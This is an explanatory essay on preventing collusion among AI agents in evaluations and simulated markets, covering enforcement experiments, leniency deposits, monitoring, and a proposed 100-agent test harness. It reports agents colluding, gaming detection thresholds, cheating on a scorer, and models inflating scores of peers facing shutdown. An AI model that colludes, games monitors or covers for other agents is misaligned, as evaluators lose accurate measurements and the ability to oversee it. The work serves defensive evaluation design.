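An AI agent that breaks the rules could lose reward, tools, access to messaging or its place in the environment. Idowu and colleagues cite an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024) with pricing programs that learn by trial and error. The programs lost reward when they charged more than the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew.

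Sanctions require someone to hold responsible. Investigators can trace a cartel's decisions to particular people, but they may not be able to tell which agent, or which part of its training, produced a collusive result. A developer could also evade a platform's ban on an agent by changing 1% of the model's parameters and launching it again under a new name.

Every test run ends anyway, so banning an agent in run 37 has no effect on its copy in run 38. The evaluator can instead lower the score of the current run, which should matter to agents that try as hard to pass as OpenAI's did in July. It can also count the misconduct against the model as a whole, which gives the developer a reason to fix it.

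### A written ban compared with enforced rules

A written ban on collusion would be much simpler than outside enforcement, but agents trying to maximise profit may ignore it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested such a ban in *Institutional AI* and concluded that "declarative prohibitions do not bind under optimisation pressure".

Their simulated market has two firms, each run by a language model, and two products. Every round, the firms decide how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. The more they make of a product, the lower its price. They cannot message each other, but they can see past prices, quantities and profits.

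The firms can collude by each giving up a different product, which leaves each with a monopoly on the other. The market is copied from an earlier study, in which a product's price was 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity the firms made of it. Suppose each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the product that is cheaper for one firm is more expensive for the other. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it can sell 60 units at $70 and earn $1,800.

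The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. The first condition had no rules. In the second, the prompt prohibited colluding, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned firms that their decisions might be monitored. In the third, a program checked the public record for suspicious patterns. It could issue warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms that returned to competing could regain good standing.

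The researchers rated each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), depending on how far the firms specialised and dominated a product compared with competing firms.

| Condition | Average rating | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The ban reduced severe collusion from 45 runs to 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its effect also varied by model. The average rating fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. In the wiki experiment by Tan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed a written ban completely, while Gemma 3 27B mostly ignored it. Bans are therefore unreliable, but the general claim that they do not bind agents is too strong.

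Enforcement clearly worked better, but it is less clear why. Firms under the enforced rules also received a notice each round with their status and advice to diversify across products. No condition had the notices without the fines, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the fines. The threat of punishment was rarely enough by itself, since 81 of the 90 runs included at least one enforcement action. In total, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and suspended firms 12 times.

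The program also looked for specialisation and dominance, the same things that determined the rating. Two firms could score well on both measures while sharing both products equally, keeping output low and charging high prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Comparing the prices customers paid would be a useful additional check.

### Changing the game so that collusion does not pay

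The size of the penalty matters, and so does the chance of getting caught. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which enforcement should deter a firm that cares only about profit:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that the evidence triggers enforcement, S is the loss that follows, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. In the market above, Δπ is 1,800 − 1,444 = $356 a round. If the chance of enforcement is 50%, the loss must be at least $712 to deter collusion. A fine of 35% of the colluders' $1,800 profit would be $630, which is too little, but a fine of 75% would be $1,350, which is enough.

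Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), define collusion more generally, by what the players gain and lose, whether or not they act in secret or intend any harm. Under their definition, a combination of strategies is collusive if the colluders do better under it than under another combination, at someone else's expense. Zeng and Rudzicz, who use the definition in their own games, explain that "strong" collusion also requires both combinations to be Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. An evaluator can therefore rule out strong collusion by changing the game so that the collusive combination is no longer an equilibrium. Foxabbott and colleagues report that three interventions on a game reduced collusion in theory and in experiments.

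Suppose two agents take the same test and can trade answers. A trade works only if both take part, and an agent that offers one loses time worth one point. The table shows one agent's score.

| Agent's choice | Partner works alone | Partner trades |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 10 | 10 |
| Trade, same questions | 9 | 14 |
| Trade, different questions | 9 | 9 |

When both agents get the same questions, there are two equilibria: both work alone, or both trade. They score more by trading, but the evaluator no longer learns what each can do. When they get different questions, they always score less by trading than by working alone. The evaluator could instead give both agents the same questions and penalise trading. If it had a 40% chance of catching a trade, the penalty would have to exceed 10 points to outweigh the 4-point gain.

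The definition does not settle which cooperation is bad. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* gives the example of an agent that tries to hack a data centre until a monitor and a human stop it. The monitor and the human cooperate to the agent's disadvantage, but nobody would want to prevent that. Evaluators still have to decide whose losses count, which is easier in a test, where they write the rules, than in an open market.

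### Hiding information and removing threats

Regulators also change how markets work to make collusion harder, which Idowu and colleagues call market design. Sealed bids, for example, let a cartel member undercut the others before they notice, whereas in an open auction they could see the bid and retaliate at once. The European Commission also got container shipping companies to stop announcing the prices they intended to charge.

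Designers could hide or delay information about what other AI agents do, change agents' names between rounds, and mix different models. Hiding prices would have made collusion harder in Anthropic's pricing game, where sellers matched one another's prices on a public list. But agents may coordinate through other signals, such as the timing of their actions.

The evidence on mixing models is inconsistent. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion. In the two-firm market, however, mixed pairs colluded about as much as same-model pairs. Without rules, mixed pairs had an average rating of 3.2 and same-model pairs had an average of 3.0.

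Developers can also discourage retaliation during training, since fear of it can hold a cartel together. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, reduce a learning program's reward when its behaviour depends on whether its rival cooperated:

shaped reward = r − λ · TV

Here r is the ordinary reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and TV (total variation distance) measures how different the two patterns of behaviour are. Suppose a program can charge only a high or a low price. If it charges the high price 90% of the time after its rival does the same, but 20% of the time after its rival undercuts it, TV is 0.7. A program that ignores what its rival did has a TV of 0 and receives no penalty.

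Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, under their assumptions, a strong enough penalty eliminates stable two-player collusion that depends on threats. In simulated markets, their method substantially reduced collusion. But an evaluator who tests finished models cannot use it, and it would have done little about the July message board, where agents helped each other mostly without threats.

Rules can also change how already trained language models behave. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes an experiment in which six models played games where selfish choices hurt everyone. On a scale from 0 (everyone acts selfishly) to 1 (full cooperation), they averaged 0.07 without special rules, 0.59 when they met repeatedly and 0.80 when they could sign binding contracts. Reputation helped less, with averages of 0.32 when the models saw a partner's recent record and 0.23 when they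 also saw the records of that partner's former partners.

Colluders could use the same tools to hold one another to a deal, and Tewolde's group is studying whether they do. An evaluator who wants independent runs should therefore avoid giving agents contracts or repeated contact. The weak results for reputation raise doubts about Idowu and colleagues' proposal to give agents trust scores.

### Rewards for agents that report others

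Leniency policies that grant full immunity only to the first cartel member to confess give every member reason to worry that another will confess first. The truck maker MAN, for example, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by exposing the trucks cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar immunity for AI agents, as well as separate whistleblower agents that earn a reward for finding collusion.

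Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, tested rewards for reporting collusion with ten agents that chose tasks worth 100 each. Between two and five of the agents could collude to take more of the work or block others from reaching it. Every agent paid a deposit when it joined. The first colluder to report the scheme before it did any damage received the other colluders' deposits. Reporters also paid a second deposit, which they lost if the report was false.

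Without the first deposit, agents always colluded. With no randomness in the models' outputs, a deposit of 1,000 cut the collusion rate to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the deposit had to be 2,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2. At the highest randomness the researchers tested, it took deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring the rate close to zero for all models.

Anonymity and the reward for reporting both reduced collusion. With a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose from 63% to 85% when reporters were no longer anonymous. With a deposit of 500, GPT-5.4's rose from 53% to 67% without the reward.

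The experiment supports paying for reports, but the accompanying proof does not explain the results. The paper's formula requires a deposit of about 50,000 to deter two agents that could take all 1,000 tasks, but far smaller deposits worked. Colluders probably gained much less than the formula assumes, or the models responded to the rules without calculating their payoffs exactly.

The payment scheme also makes false accusations more attractive the more agents they name. An agent that accuses four innocent agents risks one deposit to win four, so it profits on average if the manager believes it more than one time in five. If it accuses only one agent, the manager would have to believe it more than half the time. Liu and colleagues rely on an honest manager who checks whether the accused agents go on to do what the report predicted.

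Idowu and colleagues also point out that agents could take turns colluding and reporting to collect rewards, or could punish those that report. They add that an agent that has learned a collusive habit without representing it as collusion may have nothing to report.

### Monitoring and governance

Authorities that buy goods and services use statistics to flag suspicious bids, then investigate them. Evaluators of AI agents can similarly record messages, actions and changes to shared memory, then audit the runs that look suspicious. Idowu and colleagues recommend auditing some runs at random too, so that agents cannot avoid scrutiny just by learning what triggers an alarm. Auditors could also replay a run with a communication channel removed to see whether the coordination persists.

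Governance covers who makes and applies the rules. Companies bidding for public contracts may have to certify that they prepared their bids independently, and outside observers attend the meetings where officials compare bids on some projects. Regulators rotate staff because people who work with an industry for years may start to share the views of the people they regulate. Similar measures for AI agents include outside audits, rotating the models used as monitors, and keeping the team that improves an agent's performance from setting the thresholds for detecting collusion.

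AI monitors can also come to side with the agents they monitor. METR's AI analysts sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and in the peer-preservation experiments, models inflated the scores of agents facing shutdown. The program in the two-firm market used fixed formulas, so the firms could not persuade it to excuse them, though they might learn to stay below its thresholds. Evaluators could use fixed rules for clear violations, such as submitting another run's secret, and have people or separate models review ambiguous cases.

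### A harness for 100 parallel agents

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 agents in parallel to measure how well a model solves security tasks alone. The steps below would add to isolation and shutdown measures like OpenAI's. Nobody has tested these steps together in the work described here, and half of them are inferred from incidents or from how incentives work.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Score each run independently, with its own version of the task | Inference from the payoffs |
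| Give each run its own identity | Inference from the OpenAI and AISI incidents |
| Accept reports that a task is broken | Inference from the July message board |
| Let agents report others privately | Tested by Liu and colleagues in a simulated economy |
| Plant opportunities to collude | Tested in the wiki experiment and by Zeng and Rudzicz in games |
| Penalise violations by fixed rules | Tested by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in a two-firm market |

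The evaluator should score each run independently against a fixed standard, because ranking agents against each other would reward sabotage. Agents could still share answers, so each run also needs its own randomly generated secret. Random secrets would have stopped the July agents from calculating their flags, but they would not stop agents from sharing advice on real attacks.

**Separate identities.** Each run gets its own credentials, which work only until the run ends and only for the services it needs. The logs can then link every file and message to one run, which makes it easier to assign responsibility. Other agents do not need to see these identities.

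**Broken tasks.** An agent should be able to submit "this task cannot be solved" and get credit if that is true. Suppose a correct report earns half as much as a solution and a wrong one earns nothing. An agent with a 20% chance of solving its task would expect more credit from reporting than from trying if it thinks the task is more than 40% likely to be broken, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The evaluator can include tasks known to be broken and tasks known to be solvable to check whether agents report accurately or just give up.

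**Reports about other agents.** Few of the July agents considered alerting a human, and some of those that did saw no way to reach one. The instructions should name a private channel to the evaluator and promise that an honest report will not lower the agent's score. A small flat reward, given only if the logs support the report, would remove the incentive to accuse as many agents as possible.

**Planted opportunities.** In a separate batch of runs, the evaluator leaves a note containing a random answer in a shared service. No agent could otherwise know the answer, so any agent that submits it has used the note. Any agent that reports the note shows that the reporting channel works. If none of 100 agents uses the note, the true rate could still be about 3%, because a 3% rate would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test measures whether agents accept help, but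 not whether they would look for it.

*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* recommends studying agents' inclination to collude separately from their ability to do so. Its author plans to propose research on models that are deliberately made very good at coordinating. An evaluator could put such models in the harness to test whether the safeguards work against agents that are trying to collude.

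**Penalties.** An agent fails the run if it uses another run's secret or posts to a service it may only read from. Suspicious similarity between copies of one model should lead only to a review.

### The costs of separation and enforcement

Strict separation prevents the behaviour that some tests are meant to study. If the harness works, none of the 4,950 possible pairs among the 100 agents interact, so the evaluator learns nothing about how they divide work, handle conflict or spread a false claim. A second set of runs with one permitted, recorded channel could show this, but it adds to the cost. Making 100 versions of a task is also expensive, and if some are harder than others, the scores become harder to compare.

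Enforcement can go wrong even when the rules are sensible. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* warns that, besides discouraging useful cooperation, enforcement can lead to punishment cascades and failures to repair relations afterwards. The two-firm market's route back to good standing was meant to address this, but a short test run may end before an agent can use it.

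A monitor that can fail a run also becomes a target, and OpenAI's July agents would have had as much reason to attack it as they had to attack the scorer. The monitor should therefore run on separate machines, receive log copies that agents cannot change, and treat any instructions in the logs as evidence and never follow them. Even then, a monitor that relies on a language model could be biased towards the agents, so people would need to check a sample of the cases it dismissed as well as those it flagged.
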